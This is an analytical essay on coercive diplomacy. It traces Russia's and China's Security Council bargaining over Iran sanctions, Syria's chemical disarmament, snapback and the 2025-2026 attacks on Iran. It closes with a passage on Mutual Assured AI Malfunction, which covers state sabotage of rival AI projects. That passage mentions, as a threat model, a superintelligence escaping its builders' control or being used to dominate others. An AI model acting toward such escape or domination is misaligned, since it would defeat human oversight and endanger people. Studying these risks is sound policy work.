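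Russia was finishing Iran's first nuclear power station at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast. The resolution restricts work on heavy-water reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium for bombs, but does not mention existing cooperation on light-water reactors such as Bushehr. This exemption let Russia keep a valuable contract. The Americans gave up almost nothing, since they had already dropped their objections to Bushehr under George W. Bush, partly because Russia had agreed to take back the spent fuel.

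Outside the text, Russia also obtained some of the relief it had been seeking from US sanctions on Russian companies punished for dealings with Iran. In March 2010 the United States announced that it would lift sanctions on Glavkosmos, a space organization, and in May, less than a month before the vote, it removed restrictions on four more Russian entities. American newspapers called this a last attempt to secure Russian support, and some senators objected. It looks more like a favour given directly in exchange for support than anything else in the Iranian or Syrian negotiations. But the permanent members had agreed on a draft a few days before the May announcement, so that favour is more likely to have rewarded or protected Russia's decision than to have caused it.

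### The S-300 missiles

Russia's most important concession concerned the S-300, a long-range air defence system that the resolution did not ban. Russia had agreed in December 2007 to sell the system to Iran for $800 million, but had then put off delivering it. Michael McFaul, who advised Obama on Russia, said the Americans raised the sale at every high-level meeting in Moscow. They argued that delivery would make an Israeli attack more likely, presumably because Israel would want to strike before the missiles were working. Israel also applied pressure when Lieberman, visiting Moscow in June 2009, pointed out that it could resume arms sales to Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia the previous summer.

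Resolution 1929 banned the sale to Iran of the major weapons listed in a United Nations register. Russia made sure that this definition left out the S-300. The resolution only asked states to show restraint in selling all other arms. Burns recalled that the Russians opposed any formal obligation "right until the very end", but "agreed on the side to rip it up".

After the vote, Russia's arms export agency said that the contract would be frozen, while the Foreign Ministry said that the resolution did not cover it. Medvedev settled the matter on 22 September 2010 with a decree banning the sale. Robert Einhorn was "baffled" that the decree cited Resolution 1929, because he knew that negotiators had written the resolution to exclude the missiles. Gary Samore considered the ban "a nice gift". Their surprise is hard to reconcile with Burns's account of a side agreement. Perhaps few officials knew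 of the understanding, or few expected Russia to honour it.

Wallander thought the ban served Russia's interests because Iran's opponents were in less of a hurry to attack while Iran had no S-300s, which let Russia argue for more diplomacy. If she was right, Russia gave up the sale partly for the reason the Americans had been giving Moscow, and the fear of an Israeli strike affected Russia's arms trade more than its vote.

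The informal arrangement also let Russia reverse its decision. In April 2015, less than two weeks after Iran and the P5+1 had announced the outline of a nuclear deal, Putin lifted the S-300 ban with a decree of his own. If Resolution 1929 had covered the S-300, he would have had to violate the resolution or wait for the Security Council to change it.

### Two weeks of talks on Resolution 2118

Under the American-Russian agreement of 14 September 2013, the Security Council "should" impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke the terms or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. The two governments then had to turn this into a resolution, and they disagreed about whether it would threaten force. Kerry said that military action was still an option. Lavrov warned that Russia would not support any resolution containing a threat of force, and the talks stalled, according to The Week's *How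 Obama's threat of force could derail the Syrian chemical weapons deal*. Elizabeth Jones of the State Department recalled the American position that Chapter VII "has to be in there, or the deal is off".

Two days after the Geneva agreement, James Jeffrey, a former American ambassador to Iraq and Turkey, pointed out in *Framework Agreement on Syria* (2013) that the United States had promised to take violations to the UN Security Council, where Russia could block any response. Russia was still denying that Assad had gassed Ghouta, so it might deny the next attack too. If the United States struck without going to the Council first, it would break at least the spirit of the agreement. Jeffrey thought that Syria would never have offered to give up its chemical weapons without the American threat, but that the terms made the threat harder to repeat. He still called the agreement possibly the "least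 bad" result available, given the opposition in Congress.

Notte notes in a later article that two other points held up the negotiators: the timetable, which Russia considered too hard on Syria, and whether Syria could turn its production plants into aircraft hangars.

Paragraph 21 of the final text is stronger than the September agreement in one respect. It says that the Council "decides", in the event of non-compliance, "to impose measures under Chapter VII", rather than that it "should" act. It also covers "any use of chemical weapons by anyone" in Syria, including use by the rebels and use of improvised weapons as well as sarin. But it does not specify any measures, so the Council would have to choose one in another resolution, which Russia could veto. The text also does not appoint anyone to rule on whether a violation has taken place.

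Lavrov made full use of these gaps. He told the meeting that any measures would have to be proportionate to a proven violation, according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *The situation in the Middle East* (2013). Kerry stressed what the United States had gained, saying that the strikes had been meant to "degrade and deter" Syria's chemical weapons capability, while the resolution sought to eliminate it.

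Russia also wanted Syria's disarmament to rest on consent. It argued that because Syria had chosen to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the work should be led by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, instead of the United Nations. The two sides compromised on an OPCW decision and a Security Council resolution, both adopted on 27 September. The OPCW's strict decision kept the mid-2014 deadline from Geneva and gave Syria only until 1 November to destroy its production equipment. Inspectors could visit any site that another member state named, unless the OPCW's head thought the visit unwarranted. The member states added that the decision set no precedent.

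Assad gained from the arrangement too. The Century Foundation, an American research institute, observed in early 2017 that the United States had in effect suspended its demand for his removal because the disarmament mission had to work with his government. When Kerry gave the Syrian government "credit" in October 2013 for moving quickly, his spokeswoman had to insist that Assad had lost all legitimacy. Rebecca Hersman, the former Pentagon official, suspected that Russia had built delays into the removal of the chemicals to keep Assad in place until the presidential election of June 2014.

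### What Syria gave up and what it kept

The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, close to the original deadline. When shipments fell behind, American officials found it helped to tell the Russians they were endangering "the Lavrov-Kerry initiative". Russia wanted credit for the operation, and after the OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, Russians asked McFaul why the prize had not gone to Putin. This desire for credit gave Washington a way to press Moscow without a Security Council vote, but only while the operation lasted.

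New attacks began before the removal was complete. On 11 April 2014, people in the rebel-held village of Kafr Zita reported that a helicopter had dropped poison gas, and many similar reports followed. The gas was chlorine, which Syria had not had to give up and which has ordinary uses in industry and water treatment, but using it as a weapon violates both the convention and Resolution 2118. After the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission at the end of April, the number of reported attacks fell sharply for three months, then rose again in August. The drop suggests that investigators alone deterred some attacks, though The Century Foundation does not say what else may have changed in the fighting.

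The mission confirmed that someone was using a toxic chemical "systematically and repeatedly", but it had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the United Nations and the OPCW, to identify the attackers. Russia could vote for the mechanism because it carried no penalties. A year later the investigators attributed two chlorine attacks to Syrian government helicopters and a mustard gas attack to the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of eastern Syria. They later attributed a third attack to the government.

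These findings tested paragraph 21. Britain and France drafted a resolution that used only Article 41, which covers measures short of force. It would have banned helicopter sales to Syria and imposed sanctions on several commanders. Russia could have negotiated these penalties down to very light ones and still kept its 2013 promise. But Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called sanctions "categorically unacceptable", and Russian officials began to question the competence of investigators Russia had helped appoint. Russia and China vetoed the draft on 28 February 2017.

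Russia had refused even non-military penalties, so fear of a Western attack cannot fully explain its position. It was also protecting Assad from blame. Russia had been fighting on his side in Syria since September 2015, and any punishment of his air force would have fallen on its own partner in the war.

On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-west Syria. Three days later President Donald Trump, without asking the Council, fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which American officials said the attack had come. Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the attack and demanding that Syria cooperate with investigators. In October it vetoed an extension of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, two days before the mechanism reported that the Syrian government was responsible for Khan Shaykhun. Russia then proposed its own version of the mechanism, which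 according to Notte won only four votes, and in November it blocked two more attempts to save the original. China helped to stop sanctions on Syria but abstained on the vetoed drafts of April, October and November.

In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, near Damascus, showing that the 2017 strike had not stopped Assad. The United States, Britain and France responded by bombing three sites they linked to chemical weapons. Reports of chemical attacks then became rare, but it is hard to know how much the bombing contributed, because the government recaptured the last rebel areas around Damascus within weeks and had less use for gas.

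With the Council blocked, Western governments turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted to create a team that could name those responsible for attacks. Notte records that Russia's representative complained that it operated "almost autonomously". The team later attributed several attacks, including Douma, to the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia had wanted the OPCW to lead in 2013 because the convention rests on consent, but it later could not stop a majority there. Unlike the Council, however, the OPCW cannot order sanctions that bind all states.

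The OPCW never accepted that Syria's original declaration was complete. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in and promised to destroy whatever remained. In 2025 the OPCW said it wanted to examine more than 100 places that might have been part of the chemical weapons programme, in addition to the 26 sites Assad had declared. Looters or bombs had damaged some of them, and Israel had struck suspected weapons sites within days of his fall. A suspected site may have held documents, equipment or nothing, so the number of sites is not a measure of how much poison Assad had kept, but the sarin used in 2017 shows that he had kept, or made again, at least some.

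### How snapback got around the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran designed it so that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. Resolution 2231 lifted the Security Council's earlier sanctions but let any of the powers in the deal bring them back through a process known as snapback. A government that thought Iran was seriously breaking the deal would first go through a dispute procedure of about five weeks, and could then notify the Council. The Council would have 30 days to vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one, the Council's president had to. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned.

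This reversed the effect of a veto. Russia could block punishment of Syria under Resolution 2118 because the Council had to pass another resolution to impose it. Under Resolution 2231, the Council had to pass a resolution to keep sanctions on Iran from returning, so the United States, Britain or France could restore them with a veto, and Russia and China could not stop it.

Russia had refused automatic penalties for Syria but accepted something close to them for Iran two years later, probably for several reasons. It already knew what the penalties would be, because the sanctions that could return were those of Resolution 1929 and the ones before it, with the limits on force and the exemptions that Russia and China had negotiated in 2010. Snapback would also expire after ten years, and existing contracts had some protection if sanctions returned. Most importantly, Russia and China wanted sanctions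 on Iran lifted, and the Western powers were unlikely to lift them without a way to bring them back.

The Security Council had never imposed sanctions on Assad's government over chemical weapons, so it had none to restore if Syria broke the agreement. The negotiators could have written penalties into Resolution 2118 that would take effect unless the Council voted otherwise, but they had little to offer Russia in return. Russia wanted the United States not to bomb Syria, and Washington could withdraw that concession on its own, as it did in 2017.

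Snapback restored all the sanctions or none, which made it a poor response to small violations. Iran had also stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Although the procedure prevented a veto, it could not make other governments apply the sanctions. When Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, Russia and China rejected the result.

### Whether the Syrian agreement was worth its price

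Critics can argue that agreements made under threat of attack will usually lack enforcement. A protector such as Russia agrees to prevent an attack, so it will refuse any clause that might authorize one later. Once the danger has passed, it also has less reason to accept lighter penalties. Syria fits this argument well. Russia agreed to Chapter VII measures in September 2013, when an American strike still seemed possible, and rejected much milder ones in 2017.

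The case for the agreement depends on what it removed and what air strikes would have achieved instead. According to Derek Chollet, an assistant secretary of defense at the time, strikes would have destroyed at most 25 to 30 per cent of Syria's chemical weapons. The rest would have stayed with Assad, or with whoever captured the depots. This was a real danger, since the Islamic State seized large parts of Syria in 2014. The Century Foundation also compares the deaths caused by sarin and chlorine. The rockets that hit Ghouta carried less than half a ton of sarin and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. An opposition-friendly tally of about 130 chlorine attacks over the following two years found around 70 deaths.

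That comparison leaves out the terror that chlorine caused, and it ends before Khan Shaykhun. Nobody outside Assad's government knew the full size of the arsenal, so we can't say what share of it left Syria. Even so, no realistic option in 2013 would have removed more. Russia would have vetoed a resolution with automatic penalties, and the United States would have had to choose between a strike that left most of the weapons in place and no action.

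The agreement was much less successful at preventing new attacks than at removing chemicals. Russia could not undo the removal of the chemicals shipped out in 2014, but stopping new attacks required the permanent members to agree again each time. Washington bears some of the responsibility for that failure. Resolution 2118 did not take away its ability to act alone, yet it did not use force over chlorine attacks for three years after they began, and it waited until January 2017 to impose its own sanctions on senior Syrian officers in response to the investigators' findings. By then Assad had good reason to expect little punishment for small attacks.

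## Iran in 2025 and 2026: what happened to diplomacy when force was used

A threat of attack can bring a target and its protector to an agreement because agreeing prevents the attack. Once the attack has happened, that reason is gone. The attacker can threaten to strike again, and the target will find the new threat easier to believe, but it may be less willing to believe that complying will keep it safe. This depends largely on what the target was doing when it was attacked. If it had refused a demand and let a deadline pass, the attacker only did what it had said it would do. If it was still negotiating or had begun to give way, it may conclude that concessions will not protect it.

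Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. Both times, American and Iranian officials were negotiating when the attacks began.

### The talks of 2025 and the June attack

Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, while Iran was still complying. Iran later far exceeded the deal's limits and enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. In March 2025 Trump wrote to Khamenei to propose new talks, set a 60-day deadline and warned of military action if Iran refused. Khamenei reportedly agreed only after advisers told him that a war and the economic crisis could bring down the government. The threat therefore helped to persuade Iran to negotiate.

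The talks began in Oman on 12 April, with Omani officials carrying messages between the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. An Iranian news outlet reported that Iran had offered to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent for a time and later to give up high-level enrichment permanently, in return for sanctions relief. According to one account of Trump's letter, he wanted Iran to dismantle its programme and stop all enrichment. On 27 May Trump said the two sides were close to an agreement.

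On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. The sixth round of talks was due in Oman two days later. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran called off the negotiations, and on 22 June American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

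Washington could argue that Iran had let the deadline pass without meeting the demand. Iran could reply that another round of talks had been scheduled, so the last round had not been final. Israel, which was not a party to the talks, attacked first, but the United States joined nine days later, so Iran had little reason to think that Washington had been unable to restrain its ally.

### How the United Nations sanctions came back

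In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported its stated reasons as safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, which would restore the old UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Their right to use it was due to expire on 18 October. *UN Security Council rejects Russia and China's resolution to delay sanctions* (Amiri, Liechtenstein and Lederer, 2025) reported that the three governments would accept a delay if Iran resumed direct talks with Washington, let inspectors into its nuclear sites and accounted for its highly enriched uranium.

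Iran met these conditions only in part. On 9 September, in Cairo, it signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections, which Russia said also covered the bombed sites. France replied that Iran still had not disclosed where about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were, and called this "a minimal demand". On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, five short of the nine votes required. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the 2015 arrangements by six months and lost by the same count. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

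Russia did not accept the result. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the Europeans had skipped the dispute procedure and so had no right to trigger snapback (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). After the second vote, Russia told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

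The Cairo agreement is evidence that Iran was still willing to deal with inspectors after the June attack. The threat of sanctions probably helped, since Iran signed during the 30-day countdown. But Iran had warned that it would cancel the agreement if the sanctions returned, and it did so that November, after the Europeans had carried out their threat. The agreement may have achieved little anyway, because by late September Iran had admitted inspectors only to undamaged sites.

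### The attack of February 2026 and the votes that followed

Talks resumed on 6 February 2026, while the United States was assembling its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq. On 27 February Oman's foreign minister told American media that Iran had offered to dilute its 60 per cent enriched uranium to a lower level. *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (DeCamp, 2026), an article on an anti-war website, recounts his statement. The same day the IAEA reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked the next morning, and their first strikes killed Khamenei.

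Iran fired on targets in Israel and more than ten other countries, including its Gulf neighbours. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The Security Council held three notable votes in the next six weeks, listed here with the two from 2025.

| Date | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted | 4, 9, 2 | In favour |
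| 26 September 2025 | Extend the 2015 arrangements by six months | 4, 9, 2 | In favour |
| 11 March 2026 | Condemn Iran's attacks on Gulf states | 13, 0, 2 | Abstained |
| 12 March 2026 | Go ahead with a discussion of the Iran sanctions committee | 11, 2, 2 | Against |
| 7 April 2026 | Encourage defensive escorts for shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11, 2, 2 | Against (veto) |

The vote of 12 March was procedural, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, accused them of protecting their defence cooperation with Iran by blocking the committee that is supposed to oversee the restored sanctions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that Washington had used force "during the negotiation process, which rendered the diplomatic efforts futile", according to Reuters' *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026).

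The resolution of 11 March had 135 co-sponsors, which JURIST's *UN Security Council resolution condemns Iran attacks on Gulf nations* calls a record. A veto would have put Russia and China at odds with every Gulf monarchy, and China buys much of its oil from them. The text also did not authorize the use of force. In the same week, the United States voted against a draft calling for a halt to all hostilities in the region, and the Council failed to adopt it.

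The draft of 7 April began as a proposal from Bahrain to authorize "all necessary means" to keep the strait open. Russia, China and France objected. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that the sponsors then removed offensive action from the text, and later any authorization at all, hoping that Russia and China would abstain. Both countries vetoed it anyway. In 2010 and 2013 they had accepted resolutions once the wording could no longer license an attack, so this veto needs another explanation. One possibility, based on Voeten's model, is that a veto could no longer provoke the United States into acting alone because it was already at war. The draft also made demands only of Iran, on a day when Trump was threatening to bomb Iranian power plants and bridges.

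### The June memorandum

Trump had given Iran until eight that evening to reopen the strait. Before the deadline passed, the two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire mediated by Pakistan. A threat of further force can evidently still produce an agreement during a war, although Trump had postponed such deadlines before and Iran had its own reasons to want a pause. Talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April failed, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran.

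On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum. *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) reproduces the text as an American official read it out. The two governments promised not to start a war or threaten force against each other, and to negotiate a final deal within 60 days. Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was in the meantime. The United States would lift the blockade, allow oil exports, and end all sanctions on an agreed schedule under the final deal. It would also work with regional partners on a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran. The enriched uranium would at least be down-blended inside Iran under IAEA supervision, and the final deal would need a binding Security Council resolution.

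Four months of war had not produced clearly better nuclear terms for Washington. According to Oman's foreign minister, Iran had offered to down-blend its most enriched uranium before the attack. The United States had demanded that the material leave Iran, but now accepted down-blending there as the minimum. It was also making concessions to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open before the war. Iran, too, could hurt the United States and its partners by acting alone. Voeten's model does not allow for this ability, which improved the terms Iran was offered.

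The truce lasted about two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. The immediate dispute was over control of shipping, not uranium, but the two sides had already disagreed about the nuclear terms in the first week. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that US Vice-President JD Vance announced that inspectors would return, while Iran's Foreign Ministry said it would deal with the IAEA only under existing safeguards and Iranian law.

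Indirect contact between Araghchi and Witkoff in New York on 21 September produced no result. By the end of October Vance had sent Iran a letter proposing direct talks, and he later blamed the war for Republican losses in the midterm elections of 3 November. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters. Ten days later Trump said he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if there was no agreement, according to JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026). At the start of December Qatar was still trying to revive the talks. The American blockade was in force and ships were hitting mines in the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

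### What the attacks did to assurance

In November 2026 Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement was if "it is violated two months later and war resumes", and noted that fighting had restarted 15 days after the June deal. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reports his remarks and the American position that Iran had to guarantee in writing that it would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Each government wanted a promise about the other's future conduct but had little reason to believe it.

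Iran has also come to treat inspection as a danger. The June 2025 attack came one day after a finding by the IAEA's board, and the February 2026 attack came one day after an IAEA report. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that Iran's envoy pointed to the first sequence in a note to other governments before a vote in September 2026. In November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that no inspector would enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. The use of force gave Iran's government a reason, or at least an excuse, to keep inspectors out, whereas the threat of force in 2013 had led Syria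 to let them in.

These statements are also bargaining positions. A government that wanted to hide uranium, or to be rewarded for revealing it, would say the same things whether or not it feared another attack. Iran already had reason to distrust American promises before the attacks, because Trump had abandoned the 2015 deal. In September 2025 Araghchi blamed the crisis on that withdrawal and on European conduct. Iran also kept negotiating after both attacks and signed a memorandum with the government that had just killed its supreme leader. Iran could therefore still be reassured to some extent, but the attacks probably made it demand more. It now wanted a written pledge against force, a binding Council resolution and large economic benefits, whereas Syria in 2013 had settled for the prospect of not being bombed.

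By late 2026 the United States had shown twice that it would attack, yet Iran was refusing even to meet. Araghchi told reporters on 31 October that there was "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". This fits Quillen's point that a more credible threat can weaken assurance. But the threat may also have become less believable. The Arms Control Association judged a new escalation unlikely because both American parties would resist it. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, took Vance's letter as a sign of Iranian strength, so Iran may have been refusing because it thought it was winning.

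### Iran's uranium and the inspectors

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. The IAEA calculated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The 2015 deal had allowed it 300 kilograms in all. France told the Council in March 2026 that the stockpile was enough for ten nuclear devices. The agency no longer knows where any of this uranium is or what condition it is in, and in its report of 13 November 2026 it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some.

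The IAEA believes that Iran has stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and it has seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. Araghchi said in June 2026 that the material was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no immediate plan to retrieve it (Guldogan, *Vance says nuclear inspectors to return to Iran under peace deal*, 2026). Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that inspectors were about to visit in June 2025 and have never seen. The agency is increasingly worried about the plant, according to Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran has let inspectors into Bushehr and some other undamaged sites, but not into any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

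The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and stopped it from enriching uranium to near weapons grade. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The second war did not fundamentally change the state of the programme, and key materials and technology survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). Iran can probably produce less enriched uranium than it could in early 2025, but other governments know much less about what it still has. That matters for any agreement because negotiators must first establish how much uranium there is to dilute.

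### Whether force ended great-power cooperation

On one reading, the attacks ended what was left of great-power cooperation on Iran. In February 2006 Russia and China voted with the majority of the IAEA's board to report Iran to the Security Council, which led to the first UN sanctions. On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, but this time Russia and China voted against. They joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action, as quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Russia and China both blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the crisis.

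The order of events does not support this reading well. Russia and China had already voted against IAEA resolutions criticizing Iran in 2022 and 2024. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, they opposed the finding that Iran was in breach. By then the United States had left the nuclear deal, and Russia was using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine. In March 2025, soon after Trump set his deadline, Russian and Chinese diplomats met Iran's in Beijing and called for an end to sanctions and threats of force. The American threat was serious enough to move Khamenei, but it apparently did not lead Russia or China to put any public pressure on Iran.

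Russia and China did not give Iran unconditional support once the attacks began. Russia's January 2025 partnership treaty with Iran contained no promise of mutual defence, and neither Russia nor China entered either war. They also did not block the condemnation of Iran's attacks on the Gulf states. Two days before the Israeli attack in 2025, Ryabkov offered to take Iran's surplus enriched uranium to Russia and turn it into reactor fuel, an idea similar to the 2009 fuel swap. Russia repeated the offer during the fighting and volunteered to mediate. The offer is consistent with wanting to prevent a war, keep the uranium out of a weapon or gain some influence over the settlement. Nothing came of it, and Pakistan, Qatar and Oman did most of the mediating in 2026.

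The second reading explains the votes better, but the attacks probably still made Russian and Chinese help harder to obtain. In 2013 Moscow persuaded Assad to disarm by telling him that the Americans would not bomb him if he did. Russia and China could not credibly tell Iran the same after June 2025. On 26 September that year China's representative asked the United States to "commit unequivocally" to no further strikes. A protector that wanted to press Iran for concessions would have needed such a commitment. But Russia and China's draft that day asked little of Iran, and Denmark objected that it did not even call for full cooperation with inspectors. Washington gave no commitment, so it is impossible to tell whether the two powers would have asked more of Iran if it had.

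Russia and China also had little part in the negotiations. They were parties to the 2015 nuclear deal, but the talks of 2025 and 2026 were between the United States and Iran. The June memorandum would have brought them in only at the end, for the Security Council vote on a final deal. They would have had little reason to oppose a resolution lifting sanctions they already regarded as void, so a vote in favour would not have shown that either the threats or the attacks had changed their position.

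## Whether threats to sabotage AI projects are credible

Some strategists expect the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, to threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, and think such threats could keep the peace. But both countries could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have when the United States and Israel attacked it.

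### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for ten years; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that states would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, as a threat to their survival however it turned out. The rival might use the superintelligence to dominate everyone else, perhaps by finding ways to disable their nuclear forces, or might lose control of it and endanger the whole world, including its own citizens.

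A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would do little to reassure rival states. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that Russia would take no comfort from such a pledge by the United States. Assurance is already hard in ordinary coercive diplomacy, and a state making this promise would soon be strong enough to break it without penalty.

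Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the danger would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. A lead of a few months might then grow too large for any rival to overcome. They argue that states that saw this coming would sabotage the project before it finished, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

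The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert disruption, to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to threats against things unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the target a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and because most AI companies have weak security.

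The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War arrangement in which a nuclear attack would have brought devastating nuclear retaliation. MAIM instead threatens action before an AI project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja say it is closer to what the United States has done to Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a policy and as a description of the position the leading AI powers are already in. Hendrycks and Schmidt were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected it to "become the default regime" as nations recognised the possibility. Under the policy, governments would leave their AI projects open to sabotage while making the standoff less dangerous. They would discuss which activities they could not tolerate, clarify the steps of the escalation ladder,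 avoid fortifying their data centres and eventually accept inspections. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney writes that a government that wants this arrangement should also build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The claim that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage fits awkwardly with a policy of leaving them unprotected. If the projects were bound to stay vulnerable, nobody would need the policy. It matters only if states could protect their projects, and in that case the threat of sabotage may not last.

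### The condition for a credible threat

Sabotage has to pass the same test as the superpower's threat to act alone in Voeten's model: carrying it out must leave the threatener better off than doing nothing. Let p be the chance that sabotage works, L the loss it would prevent, and C its full cost, including any retaliation. The threat is credible if

p × L > C

Suppose a state expects to lose 100 if its rival completes a decisive AI project, and 40 if it attempts sabotage. With a 60 per cent chance of success, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 60, which is more than 40, so the threat is credible. With a 30 per cent chance, it prevents an expected loss of only 30, and the state would do better to leave the project alone. The break-even point is 40 per cent. If the rival cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 60 to 30 per cent by moving its computers to fortified or scattered sites,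 it makes the threat no longer credible without threatening anyone in return.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar formula for a nuclear first strike. A strike is justified when the attacker's gain exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of success, I is the cost of the strike itself, and D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails. If I is 10 and D is 50, the gain must exceed 50 when the chance of success is 60 per cent, and 150 when it is 30 per cent.

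That formula is too favourable to sabotage because it includes the damage D only if the attack fails. A successful nuclear first strike destroys the weapons the other side would have used to retaliate, but wrecking a data centre leaves its missiles intact. If retaliation followed whether or not the sabotage succeeded, the gain needed to justify it at a 60 per cent chance of success would rise from 50 to 100.

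The state building the AI can also make sabotage less attractive by reducing the loss its rival expects. If convincing restraint cut that loss from 100 to 60, a 60 per cent chance of success would be worth only 36 to the rival, less than the cost of 40. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States might do this. One speculative idea is to rig valuable American assets, such as AI systems or weapons, to degrade automatically if there is credible evidence that the United States has broken its promise of restraint. The United States could evade the arrangement by training new AI systems without the mechanism, so discovering such systems would also have to trigger the degradation. The promise's credibility would then depend on the rival's ability to find them.

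### Seeing a decisive project in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubted that a rival would know when to act. They pointed out that early-warning systems can detect incoming nuclear missiles, while an AI project might be hidden underground or spread over many sites. Even if it were in plain view, foreigners might not be able to tell how dangerous it was. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, likewise argued that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

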